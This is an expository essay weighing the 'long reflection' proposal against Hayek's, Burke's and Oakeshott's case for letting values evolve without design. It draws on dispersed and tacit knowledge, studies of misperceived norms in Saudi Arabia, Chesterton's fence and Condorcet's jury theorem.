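# Leaving values to evolve: spontaneous order, tradition and dispersed knowledge

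## The dispute and the argument in outline

Writers disagree about what should steer changes in values over the long run. Some want humanity to set aside a period to deliberate together and work out what is worth pursuing before it makes its largest choices. Others reply that inherited norms contain knowledge that no such deliberation could reconstruct, and that values do better when they change through countless separate decisions with nobody in charge. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, the statesman Edmund Burke and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott.

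"The key issue is which values will guide the future," wrote William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's critical review *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes the passage. Both camps could accept MacAskill's claim, but they disagree about whether people should settle on those values by reasoning or leave them to a process that nobody directs.

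### The long reflection

The best-known proposal of the deliberate kind is the long reflection, which MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommends a strategy in three phases, which *What is existential security* lists from the book. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of its prospects is low and stays low. In the long reflection, people then take their time to consider which possible future would best fulfil humanity's potential. They start working to bring that future about only after this reflection.

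MacAskill described the middle phase more fully in two 2018 interviews, excerpted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020). He began with past moral errors. His example was Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. People today probably make equally serious mistakes without noticing, and a civilization that spread to other stars would take its mistakes with it. So MacAskill wanted people to postpone spreading to other stars, keep as many options open as they can, and meanwhile research what is of value without committing to one moral theory or method in advance. AI systems could supply arguments, but he called it reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted humans to make the judgments, at least at first.

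The inquiry need not end in agreement. MacAskill could imagine a compromise in which part of civilization pursues art and flourishing and another part pursues states of pure bliss. He also considered a scheme with no common inquiry, which would divide the universe into ten billion shares, one for each living person, and let the owners trade. He expected a pretty good outcome but worried that, if some moral view is correct, many of the owners would miss it.

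Suggestions for the length of the period differ by a factor of thousands. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's wiki, lists several: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. In the other interview MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. These figures express a sense of proportion and are not estimates of how long the work would take. MacAskill thinks humanity or its successors may last for billions of years, and 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of one billion.

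Proponents have since loosened the idea of a long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in its favor, reports that Ord never meant it as an exact proposal, and argues that AI able to do intellectual work could achieve more in a few years than humans would in a thousand. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats it as one candidate for a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach or sustain such a period. The argument from Hayek, Burke and Oakeshott would apply even if humanity could, and it also applies to any other convened reflection, meaning any organized effort, by a body or by humanity at large, to work out which values should guide the future.

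### Norms, traditions and grown orders

A norm is a rule of conduct that the people in a group follow, expect of one another and enforce, even if only by showing disapproval. A value is something people consider good or worth pursuing, and norms are one way they express their values. A town that values honesty, for example, will usually have norms about keeping promises and weighing goods fairly in the market. Tradition consists of the norms, practices and judgments that one generation passes to the next. Newcomers learn them largely by imitating others and taking part, as when children learn to wait their turn, which most do well before they could justify it.

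Undesigned value change is change in values that results from many people's separate actions and that nobody planned as a whole. Individuals can still act deliberately. Campaigners against slavery knew what they wanted, and novelists and preachers often set out to change minds. The change is undesigned because no one decided on the overall result and arranged for everybody to reach it.

Language shows how a pattern can arise without a designer. English speakers say "a big red ball", never "a red big ball", though few could state the rule they are following. Words change meaning as speakers copy one another, and grammarians write the rules down afterwards. Hayek (1981) recalls in *Kinds of Order in Society* that people once credited language, morals, law, writing and money to an inventor or to an agreement among wise men. He called such patterns spontaneous orders, meaning regular social patterns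 that human action produces but nobody designs. An order here is a state of affairs in which knowing one part lets us form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of proving correct, as when a listener guesses the end of a sentence from its beginning.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) used two Greek words to distinguish made orders from grown ones. A *taxis* is a made order, such as an order of battle. Somebody puts the elements in their places or directs their movements, so the order serves its maker's purpose and can be no more complicated than its maker can survey. A *kosmos*, which he also spelled cosmos, is a grown order that forms when many elements follow certain rules in responding to their own surroundings. Since nobody has to comprehend it, it can reach any degree of complexity. It has no purpose of its own, although the people who live in it may find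 it indispensable for pursuing theirs.

Relying on a grown order allows more complexity but gives less control. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms, but cannot place each atom. Hayek thought that people who change a society's general rules can likewise influence the overall character of the resulting order, but never its detail.

He did not think that everything undesigned is orderly, let alone good. If everyone followed a rule of attacking strangers on sight, or of running away from them, behavior would be perfectly regular but there would be no society. He also separated the spontaneity of an order from the origin of its rules. A spontaneous order could in principle rest entirely on rules that somebody drafted, though in the societies we know, most rules of morals and custom grew without a drafter. The argument about values depends on where the rules come from,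 so the fact that traders can form a successful spontaneous order under a parliament's laws does not show whether a parliament could write a morality.

Some readers doubt this contrast. In Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009), the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell sums up an objection from the lawyer Timothy Sandefur: every spontaneous order contains constructed parts, so whether we call an order made or grown depends on our point of view. The objection has some force, since a constitutional convention looks like pure design to its delegates but like one episode in a long unplanned contest a century later. Hayek himself treated families, firms and governments as made orders inside a larger grown one. The distinction still seems to hold as a matter of degree, depending on how far a single plan fixes the result. A long reflection would fall somewhere on that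 scale. Ten billion people debating would not be following orders, but their debate would have an organized purpose and end in a conclusion to act on.

### The argument in five premises

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 1974, argued that market prices let people use knowledge that no planner could collect. He later applied this idea to law and morals, and the argument below owes most to him. Edmund Burke (1729–1797), an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) to oppose the attempt to rebuild a state from first principles. He believed that old institutions hold the experience of many generations, and that anyone who wants to overturn them should have to give a very good reason. Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English political philosopher, attacked the belief that all real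 knowledge can be written down in a manual. He pointed out that a cook also has practical knowledge, which an apprentice can learn only by working beside someone who has it.

All three died before anyone proposed a long reflection, so the case against it outlined below is an application of their ideas.

1. Lasting norms carry knowledge that no one holds in full or can state.
2. A convened body can use only what people can state and gather.
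3. Its conclusions would therefore leave out much of what the norms contain.
4. Undesigned change keeps that knowledge and updates it.
5. So people should leave values to change without design.

Premise 1 combines two ideas that are easily confused. Dispersed knowledge is spread among many people, none of whom has all of it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in skilled conduct but cannot fully put into words. The common law, which judges build up case by case, contains both. No judge has met all the disputes behind the precedents, and Barry (1982) notes that on Hayek's view a legal order of this kind will contain rules that nobody has yet formulated. Hayek made the same claim more boldly about morals. People have more often learned to do the right thing, he wrote, "without comprehending why it was the right thing". If so, a norm can work well for a group even if its members would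 explain it wrongly or not at all.

The support for premise 2 is weaker than it first looks. Hayek's own reasoning concerns a society organized by one mind, whose plan could include only the facts that this mind had learned and digested. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years could surely pool a great many fragments of knowledge, so dispersal alone would not stop them. Tacit knowledge might, because debaters have to put things into words, and skills and habits of judgment may be lost when people try to do that. A defender of convened reflection can answer that people would go on living, working and raising children while they reflected, and could learn by experiment as well as by talk.

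The third premise follows from the first two, and its force depends on the word "much". If patient inquiry could recover nine-tenths of what a norm contains, the loss would be real but perhaps tolerable. Hayek and Burke give reasons to expect a large loss, but neither offers a way to measure it.

Hayek proposed a mechanism for premise 4. Someone breaks a customary rule because they benefit from doing so. He thought that lending money at interest and bartering with outsiders began this way. Groups that adopt the new practice prosper and attract newcomers, and the practice gradually gains acceptance without a vote. Knowledge enters this process through the effects that practices have on the groups that follow them, so the premise is vulnerable where a practice harms outsiders or does its harm a century later. The process will not correct such practices.

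The conclusion contains a "should" that appears in none of the four premises. Someone could accept them all and still favor a convened reflection because it might detect an error as grave as slavery that undesigned change would leave uncorrected for centuries. To reach 5, a defender must add that what the reflection would lose outweighs what it might find. Hayek came close to saying so when he called the pretence of knowing the right direction of progress "the extreme of hubris". He called the attitude he opposed constructivism, the belief that people should deliberately design their institutions and morals, or justify them by reason. Yet his practical advice was milder than 5. He thought people must be prepared to question every one of their rules, so long as they judge each by its fit with the others. In the earlier essay he even allowed that improving the rules may be a task for organized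 effort, though he expected more from slow piecemeal experiment than from redesign of the whole. On that reading, he objects to revising a morality all at once, and it is not obvious that a reflection lasting thousands of years must do that.

### A defense of change

Premise 4 is a defense of change. Hayek wrote that tradition "changes but can rarely be deliberately changed", and he sided with the moneylender who broke the rule. Those who want to preserve present norms need a different argument, for instance that these norms already suit any conditions likely to arise, or that every departure from them does more harm than good. The five premises support neither claim. A successful effort to freeze a moral code, whether by a government or a church, would stop the process that premise 4 relies on.

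This puts the two camps closer together than they may seem. MacAskill most fears lock-in, the fixing of particular values or institutions for a very long time. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his warning that the values humanity adopts in the next few centuries might shape the whole future. He also recommends a "morally exploratory world", open to many values, in which better ones tend to spread, and this has much in common with Hayek's picture. Both reject blueprints for a perfect society. They differ over what happens when nobody guides how society develops. In his Forethought essay MacAskill argues that without a positive vision people will get whatever market and geopolitical pressures produce, and he sees little reason to expect the result to be close to as good as it could be. Hayek thought it fortunate that civilization had outgrown collective control, because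 otherwise "we would probably smother it".

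## Dispersed and tacit knowledge: from prices to norms

Hayek's trust in processes that nobody directs grew out of a dispute among economists in the 1930s and 1940s over whether a central board could allocate a country's resources as well as markets do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) began by supposing, in the planners' favor, that one mind knew every resource, every technique and everything people want. Finding the best use of the resources would then be a problem of pure logic. Economists had worked out that, in any solution, everyone who uses two materials must be willing to exchange one for the other at the same rate. Suppose a cannery would give up two tons of copper for one more ton of tin, while a foundry would give up a ton of tin for one ton of copper. The tin is then badly allocated, because the foundry could trade some of it for the cannery's copper and leave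 both firms better off.

But no mind ever has all these facts. They exist, Hayek wrote, only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people hold. He conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was thinking of everyday knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows what has just come up for sale, and a foreman knows which machine is idle.

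### The price of tin

Suppose a tin mine closes. Its regular customers find out at once, look for tin elsewhere and offer more for it, so the price rises. A manufacturer on another continent, who has never heard of the mine, sees that tin has become more expensive and uses less of it, perhaps by packing his goods in glass. Demand for glass then rises, and glassmakers and their suppliers adjust. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes and to the substitutes of those substitutes, although only a few people know how it began.

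Hayek thought it very significant that the manufacturer's response doesn't depend on why tin became scarcer. He would do the same if the mine were still open and somebody had invented a profitable new use for tin. He only needs to know how scarce tin has become relative to the other things he could use, and he can learn that from a single number, the price. Each trader sees only a small part of the market, but these parts overlap, so the market as a whole reaches roughly the allocation that an all-knowing mind would have chosen.

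Hayek gave several reasons why a planning board would fail to collect the same facts. It would have to work from statistics, and statisticians ignore small differences when they compute totals. They would add together two stocks of tin that differ in quality and location, though those differences may decide whether a given factory can use either. The facts also change daily, as one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in. Much of what people know is useful only if they make the decision themselves or willingly help whoever does.

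These difficulties do not depend on selfishness. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out that Hayek's mentor, Ludwig von Mises, had also stressed the lack of incentives under socialism, whereas Hayek argued that planners would lack the information they needed even if everyone were eager to serve. Hayek's claim is the more interesting one for the dispute about values, since nobody expects a convened reflection to fail merely because its members are lazy or corrupt.

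Hayek accepted that prices never adjust perfectly and claimed only that they move people in the right direction. He argued that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept what even its critics valued, in particular people's freedom to choose their own pursuits and so to use their own knowledge. He did not claim that history had produced the best possible system.

### Scattered knowledge and unspoken knowledge

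The first premise of the argument joined dispersed knowledge to tacit knowledge, but knowledge can be either one without the other. The shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer is dispersed, in that few others have it, but he could pass it on in one telephone call. Almost everyone can ride a bicycle, yet almost no one could explain it well enough for a beginner to ride from the explanation alone.

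An inquirer can gather the shipper's kind of knowledge by asking enough people. Gathering the cyclist's kind requires watching people, working with them or learning to do what they do. Most of Hayek's 1945 article is about scattered knowledge, though he also remarks on how much everyone has to learn in a job after their theoretical training.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made unspoken knowledge a subject in its own right. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). He gave the example that we can recognize a familiar face among a thousand, or even a million, yet usually cannot say how. He found the same thing in science, where researchers follow hunches and informed guesses long before they can state what they are looking for.

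People can sometimes share knowledge that they cannot state. A witness who cannot describe a face can often help a police artist draw it by rejecting one nose and accepting the next. Tacit knowledge is hard to collect by questionnaire, but other methods may work. Whether AI could supply them is a question for later.

Oakeshott drew a similar distinction in his essay "Rationalism in Politics", and Falck paraphrases it clearly in *Romanticism in Politics*. Technical knowledge is whatever people can formulate as rules, such as those in driving manuals, Britain's Highway Code and cookery books. A student can learn it by heart, or by correspondence course, and apply it mechanically. Practical knowledge is the ability to interpret such rules when using them, and the rules are useless without it. A recipe may include the instruction to simmer a sauce until it is thick enough, but a cook learns how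 thick is enough by making sauces. Oakeshott thought this kind of knowledge could fairly be called "traditional".

Oakeshott thought no one could do without technique. Philosophy Now's *Rationalism in Politics by Michael Oakeshott* stresses that he saw technical and practical knowledge as distinguishable but never found apart. His target was the rationalist, who believes, according to an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, that a guidebook of explicit rules and principles can convey the essentials of any practice. Oakeshott suspected even Hayek of rationalism. He called the doctrine of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* "a plan to resist all planning", perhaps better than its opposite but in the same style of politics.

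Social life involves a good deal of practical knowledge. Understanding Society's *Tacit knowledge* (2009) finds it more plausible to compare what a person knows when getting through a formal dinner or a heated argument in a union hall to a rough map than to a list of beliefs. But not everything about a norm is tacit. Anyone can state the custom that dinner guests bring a gift, for example. Few people could say exactly how expensive a gift has to be before it embarrasses the host, though most adults judge this well. And perhaps neither guests nor hosts know why so many societies have such a custom.

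Polanyi and Oakeshott help explain the judgment about expense, but they help much less with the reason for the custom, because tacit knowledge is still somebody's knowledge. A cook can know when the sauce is done without being able to explain how. When Hayek wrote that people learned to do the right thing without comprehending why, he meant reasons that nobody knows, even tacitly. Calling these reasons "knowledge" makes sense only if something other than human understanding fitted the norm to its circumstances. Hayek believed that cultural selection had done this, but that claim needs separate evidence.

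The argument from scattered knowledge is also somewhat weaker when applied to morals rather than markets. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. News of a half-empty steamer is worthless once the ship has sailed, so a planner who must first collect such news will act too late. What people have learned about keeping promises or caring for the old stays useful for much longer, and an inquiry that lasted for centuries could collect it slowly. Much everyday moral judgment does concern passing circumstances, such as whether a friend needs the truth today, but a convened reflection could leave those decisions to the people involved. The case against such a reflection therefore depends more than the case against planning did on knowledge that people cannot state or do not have at all.

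### From markets to moral rules

In the 1945 article, Hayek already extended his argument from markets to culture. After explaining the price system, he added that the same problem arises with nearly all social phenomena, including language and most of our cultural inheritance. We constantly follow rules whose meaning we do not understand, he wrote, and through them "avail ourselves of the assistance of knowledge which individually we do not possess". He cited the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who thought that civilization advances by adding to the "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Hayek saw the price system as one more practice that people had stumbled upon and learned to use. In his later books, he developed these remarks into a theory of law and morals.

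The comparison between norms and prices can mean that a norm is like a single price, such as the price of tin, or like the price system as a whole. If it is like a single price, it should reflect what people currently know and change when they learn something new. If it is like the price system, it is a practice that proved useful to the societies that had it, and it need not reflect anyone's current knowledge, just as the practice of quoting prices does not change when a mine closes.

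Hayek's wording fits a comparison between norms and the price system as a whole. Much of the argument's appeal, though, comes from his example of the price of tin, where we can see how people's knowledge affects a price. When a mine closes, some people find out and act on the news, and the price changes. This raises the question of how far norms come to reflect knowledge in a similar way.

### Whether norms behave like prices

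Prices summarize local information, and to some extent norms do too. A newcomer to a village who notices that nobody draws water below the tannery can guess that there is a reason, and following the custom will probably protect their health. But a price is a quantity on a common scale, so a buyer can tell slightly scarce from very scarce. Most norms lack such gradations, since people either draw the water or don't. It is also hard to tell why people follow a norm. Some villagers may know the water is foul, others may fear their neighbors' disapproval, and others may be copying people who are copying someone else.

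Economists have modeled how this kind of learning goes wrong. Frick studies people who have limited information of their own and learn mainly by watching others. If they misjudge the people they watch, their beliefs can drift away from the facts over time. How easily this happens depends on how much they are uncertain about, and simplifying what they have to learn helps. The result is mathematical and describes no particular society, but moral conduct does not look like a simple environment to learn from.

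People with better information can also move prices. A trader who hears early of the mine's closure buys tin, and his buying raises the price. He does not need anyone's permission or have to persuade anyone that he is right. If the tannery closes and one villager works out that the water is clean, she can draw it, but her neighbors may see only a woman breaking the rule. The custom changes if she convinces them, or if enough of them follow her and stay healthy. People with high status can shift a norm more easily, but knowing better is only one of many reasons people have status.

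A norm that people enforce resembles a fixed price with a fine for trading at any other. Hayek acknowledged that the price system works less well as prices become rigid, but added that the pressure then acts through the other terms of the contract. Something similar happens with norms, since people who will not openly break a rule against lying still make exceptions for tact and surprise parties. This adjustment is slow, though, and often leaves the official rule unchanged.

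Traders also profit from being right about prices. An arbitrageur, who buys a good where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, makes money if he has judged the difference correctly and loses money if he has not, so traders with poor judgment tend to run out of funds. Breaking a norm is sometimes profitable in the same way. Hayek's moneylender grew rich by ignoring the ban on interest, and others noticed. But the person who gains from breaking a norm is not always the one with the better moral judgment. Early opponents of slavery were right and mostly suffered for it while other people benefited, and those who enforced the old norm lost nothing by being wrong.

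Norms carry some local information, though it is usually coarse. Well-informed people have trouble changing them, and accuracy is rewarded only when it happens to coincide with private advantage. The comparison with prices holds best for commercial customs, which supplied many of Hayek's examples. It is weakest for norms about how to treat people with little power to object, which proponents of a long reflection worry about most.

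### What people hide from one another

If traders faced public disgrace for bidding above the going rate, buyers would soon learn very little from prices. The economist Timur Kuran thinks a good deal of social life is like this. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he distinguishes a person's private preference, which he would express without social pressure, from his public preference, which he conveys to others. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of preference falsification as the choice of a public preference that differs from the private one.

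Hiding one's real opinions is dishonest, and it also deprives other people of knowledge. Someone who privately thinks the schools are failing, but wants to pass as a supporter of the present curriculum, has to keep quiet about the evidence as well as the opinion. Other people then never hear that evidence, and may sincerely believe the schools are fine. Kuran calls this concealment knowledge falsification. He also argued that hiding opinions makes change abrupt, because support that looks solid can collapse once people discover how many others were pretending.

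Psychologists call this kind of misjudgment pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold an opinion and wrongly believe that most of the others reject it. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested for it in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives did.

Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from neighborhoods across Riyadh and grouped them into sessions of about 30 men from the same area, who on average knew half of the others in their session. Each man reported anonymously on his own phone whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. While 87 percent of the men agreed, the average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed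 too low.

Bursztyn and colleagues then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. The effect appeared among men who had underestimated their neighbors' support but not among those who had overestimated it, as one would expect if correcting their beliefs caused the increase. However, the difference between these two groups was too uncertain to count as a firm finding.

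Three to five months later the researchers phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381. Among wives whose husbands had seen the figures, 16 percent had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. Nine percent were employed outside the home, compared with 7 percent of the other wives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results rely on husbands' reports about their wives, so they are weaker evidence than the choices the men made during the session.

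To check whether the men were only telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 married men across the country online. So that some of the men never had to reveal their view on women's work, the researchers showed them a list of statements that included one on the subject and asked only how many they agreed with. They then estimated support by comparing these men's average with that of men whose list lacked that statement. Support was 80 percent by this method and 82 percent by direct questions. Of the men who guessed at other men's answers, 92 percent underestimated support.

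In a further experiment, a Saudi survey company offered 291 female job-seekers a day's work as interviewers, either by telephone from home or in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Among women told the national result, 33 percent chose the malls and 27 percent turned up to work there, compared with 18 and 15 percent of the others.

The men's silence may explain part of the error. In another survey, 59 percent said they and their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed the question. Those who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by about 40 percentage points, while those who discussed it very often were off by about 4 points. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that causation could run the other way, since a man who thinks his friends are conservative has a reason to avoid the subject.

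A short anonymous survey revealed in one session what neighbors who knew one another had not found out in years of ordinary life. They followed a norm that most of them did not privately hold, and, unlike in a market, no one stood to profit from exposing the mistake. Organized inquiry did better here than the undirected process. The task was easy, though, because the hidden knowledge was opinions that people could state in a single sentence once it was safe to do so.

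People misjudge one another widely and systematically, and not only in Saudi Arabia, according to *Misperceptions About Others* (Yang and Bursztyn 2022), which pooled studies covering 434 such perceptions and over a million observations. In the earlier working paper, Bursztyn and Yang (2021) reported that correcting these errors generally works, but that any change in behavior often appears only immediately afterwards. This gives some reason for caution about the Saudi effects, which the researchers traced for five months at most.

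### How a follower of Hayek might answer

The men in Riyadh reported their opinions, but Hayek's theory does not require a norm to reflect opinions. In his view, a rule can benefit people who see no point in it. A poll in which 87 percent of men privately reject a restriction therefore shows how unpopular the restriction is, but not how it affects families or society. Learning that would require comparing how households and communities fare with and without the norm.

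*A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) gives this reply some support. The researchers surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh and again found overwhelming support for women working outside the home, which the students again underestimated. But only 14 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women denied that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and most also thought that a preschool child is likely to suffer. On these questions the students did not overestimate their peers' opposition, and some underestimated it. When the researchers corrected the students' error about support for women's work in general, the students' own job expectations did not change.

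On this evidence, the general question about permission captured only part of a larger set of attitudes, and people neither hid nor misperceived the rest. A defender of the norm could say that it persisted because of a widely shared concern for children, which the first survey did not ask about. That is a fair warning against inferring a whole morality from one item in a questionnaire. But the students' agreement does not make them right about children, and undesigned change offers no particular protection against shared false beliefs. The comparison between the studies is also rough, because the students were mostly unmarried and the researchers did not measure what their spouses would do.

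Another answer is that Riyadh was a poor place to test undirected change. Until 2011 the law required a woman to have a guardian's permission to take a job, and many firms kept asking for it afterward. Judging undirected change by this case is like judging the price system by prices that a government fixes. Alkhuzam and colleagues add that the students misjudged attitudes that government reforms had targeted, such as those toward women's employment, but not attitudes about household roles. This suggests that policy had changed opinion faster than people noticed.

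This explanation covers only part of the evidence. About 77 percent of Saudi men in a 2010–2011 survey already supported women's right to work, so private opinion had been ahead of practice for years. Misperception also occurs in much more open societies. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that in 1968, when the United States had a free press and regular opinion polls, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites favored racial segregation. If Hayek's defense covers only norms that people can break without much penalty, it leaves out much of traditional morality, which communities have often enforced with ostracism or worse.

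The best reply stops comparing norms to a single price, such as the price of tin, and compares them only to the price system as a whole. Norms then need not reflect what people privately think or know at any given moment. If norms improve, it is because households or groups that live differently fare better and others copy them, which can happen even when everyone is too frightened or polite to speak. The Saudi findings do not refute that account, since a few months of job applications cannot show which way of life does better over generations. But defenders who take this line can no longer cite markets as a working example of how knowledge gets into norms. They have to show that selection acted on the norm in question and favored something worth having.

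## Burke's presumption in favor of tradition

Defenders of inherited norms who give up the comparison with prices can still use Burke's older argument that long-standing norms deserve the benefit of the doubt. If it succeeds, they may not need to explain how knowledge got into those norms.

### Prejudice and latent wisdom

Burke wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* that the English cherish their old prejudices "because they are prejudices", and cherish them more the longer they have lasted. He meant judgments that people hold before they reason about a particular case, such as the feeling that a promise binds them. The word "prejudice" now usually suggests hostility toward some group, but Burke used it more broadly, and his phrase "just prejudice" implies that some prejudices are unjust.

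Burke was afraid to let people live on their "own private stock of reason" because he suspected that each person's stock is small and that they would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He used "latent wisdom" to mean the good sense in a prejudice that the people who hold it have never spelled out. He believed that thoughtful people look for this wisdom instead of trying to discredit the prejudice, and that once they find it, they keep the prejudice together with the reason.

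Burke thought people should keep a prejudice even after finding the reason behind it, because the prejudice moves them to act and the bare reason may not. Someone who returns a lost wallet out of habit does not have to work out the case for honesty at the moment when keeping the money is most tempting. So reflection that recovered every reason behind a norm might still weaken the norm if people then held only the reasons.

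Burke also remarked that people who search old prejudices for latent wisdom "seldom fail" to find it. He meant this as praise for the prejudices, but it should worry his followers. Clever people can think up a justification for almost any custom, so finding one is weak evidence that the custom is wise.

In one passage Burke went much further and claimed that "no discoveries are to be made, in morality". If so, there would be nothing for a long reflection to discover. MacAskill's example of Aristotle on slavery is a good reason to doubt this claim. But a follower of Burke can drop it and hold only that most proposed moral discoveries turn out to be mistakes.

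### What the presumption requires

The presumption in favor of tradition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change a long-standing norm. The norm stays if nobody can tell whether a change would be an improvement, but a strong enough case can justify any change. Keeping a norm under this rule does not imply that the norm is good. Burke himself allowed for change, though he wanted it to serve preservation.

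Burke did not specify how strong the case against a tradition must be. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, quotes a mild version of the presumption from the scholar David Strauss in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* (2007). Strauss would give past practices the benefit of the doubt but let people discard one they are quite confident is wrong. A stricter version would demand something like proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Defense Of Burkean Conservatism* adds a separate presumption in favor of gradual change, so a reformer who has met the burden of proof may still have reason to go slowly.

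The English writer G. K. Chesterton turned a similar rule into a parable in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer comes upon a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to think again, and says she may let him destroy the fence if he can explain what it is for.

People now call this rule Chesterton's fence. Someone who says "I see no point in this" is reporting their own ignorance, which cannot justify removing anything. Someone who knows that a village avoids the water below the tannery because of the waste also knows that the custom loses its point when the tannery closes. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Against Tradition* (1996) that traditions "should be assessed, not replicated". Chesterton could have agreed, since his rule requires people to assess a tradition before they remove it.

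They would probably disagree when the assessment finds no function. A fence has a builder, who presumably had a purpose, but many norms have no builder, and Hayek thought that people often follow a useful norm for reasons nobody knows. Applied literally, Chesterton's rule would protect such a norm forever, because no one could explain its use. Under a more workable version, the reformer would have to search seriously, in proportion to what is at stake, and could go ahead if the search turned up clear harm and no function.

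### Counting the judgments of the dead

Burke's image of a bank suggests that if a great many people have judged a norm worth keeping, one critic's opinion counts for little against theirs. American legal scholars call this a many-minds argument, and they have studied it closely because the US Supreme Court sometimes relies on tradition to decide which unwritten rights the Constitution protects. Sunstein (2024), in *Dobbs and the Travails of Due Process Traditionalism*, finds a form of this approach in the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion.

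The mathematics comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. Each of *n* people judges it independently, with the same chance *p* of being right. As *n* grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below one half.

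If each of an odd number *n* of people independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of people who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, about 61 of them will be right on average, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right. That happens about 2 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

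On the many-minds reading, the 101 are people who lived under a norm at different times and judged that it should stay. They need not have met or held a vote. This reading assumes that questions such as "Is this norm good?" have correct answers. Anyone who denies that cannot apply the theorem, but proponents of a long reflection can hardly object, since they too hope to find out which values are right.

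The theorem also lets us calculate how heavy the burden of proof is. Suppose a reformer who judges such questions correctly 80 percent of the time concludes that the norm is bad, and that nothing else favors either answer. The probability that the tradition is right and she is wrong is 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.196. The probability that she is right and the tradition is wrong is 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016. When they disagree, then, the tradition is right about 92 percent of the time, so even an excellent judge ought to hesitate before rejecting it.

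### When the count misleads

That result depends on every assumption behind it. If each of the 101 people is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. *Due Process Traditionalism* (Sunstein 2008) notes that Condorcet saw this danger himself. He thought that only prejudice could make a voter do worse than chance, whereas Burke relied on prejudice to prevent errors. Sunstein's examples of traditions that may reflect such a bias include the rejection of racial intermarriage and of same-sex relations.

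Competence barely above one half does not help much either, unless the group is very large. Vermeule is too generous in suggesting that a thousand people with any average competence above one half are almost certain to get the right answer. If 1,001 people are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 74 percent of the time, although this rises above 99 percent if each person is right 55 percent of the time.

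People can also be fairly good judges on average and still share a blind spot. Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time on four questions out of five, but a common prejudice cuts this to 20 percent on the fifth. Their average is still 60 percent. A majority of 101 such people will almost always be right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so it will be right about 80 percent of the time. Adding a million people with the same prejudice would not raise that figure. Critics of tradition usually have questions like the fifth in mind. The treatment of slaves and of women is an obvious candidate, because the people with most say over the norm benefited from it.

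The theorem's independence condition causes the most trouble for Burke's followers. Vermeule explains that people can talk to one another and still judge independently, but not if one simply votes as another does. If nine people in a group of ten copy the tenth, the group in effect casts one vote. Suppose that only five of our 101 people judged the norm for themselves, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and everyone else copied the majority of the five. The tradition is then right about 68 percent of the time, and our reformer should trust herself when she disagrees with it.

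| How the 101 people judged the norm | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that the majority is right when the reformer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% | 92% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% | 4% |
| Five independently, each right 60% of the time; the rest copied | 68% | 35% |
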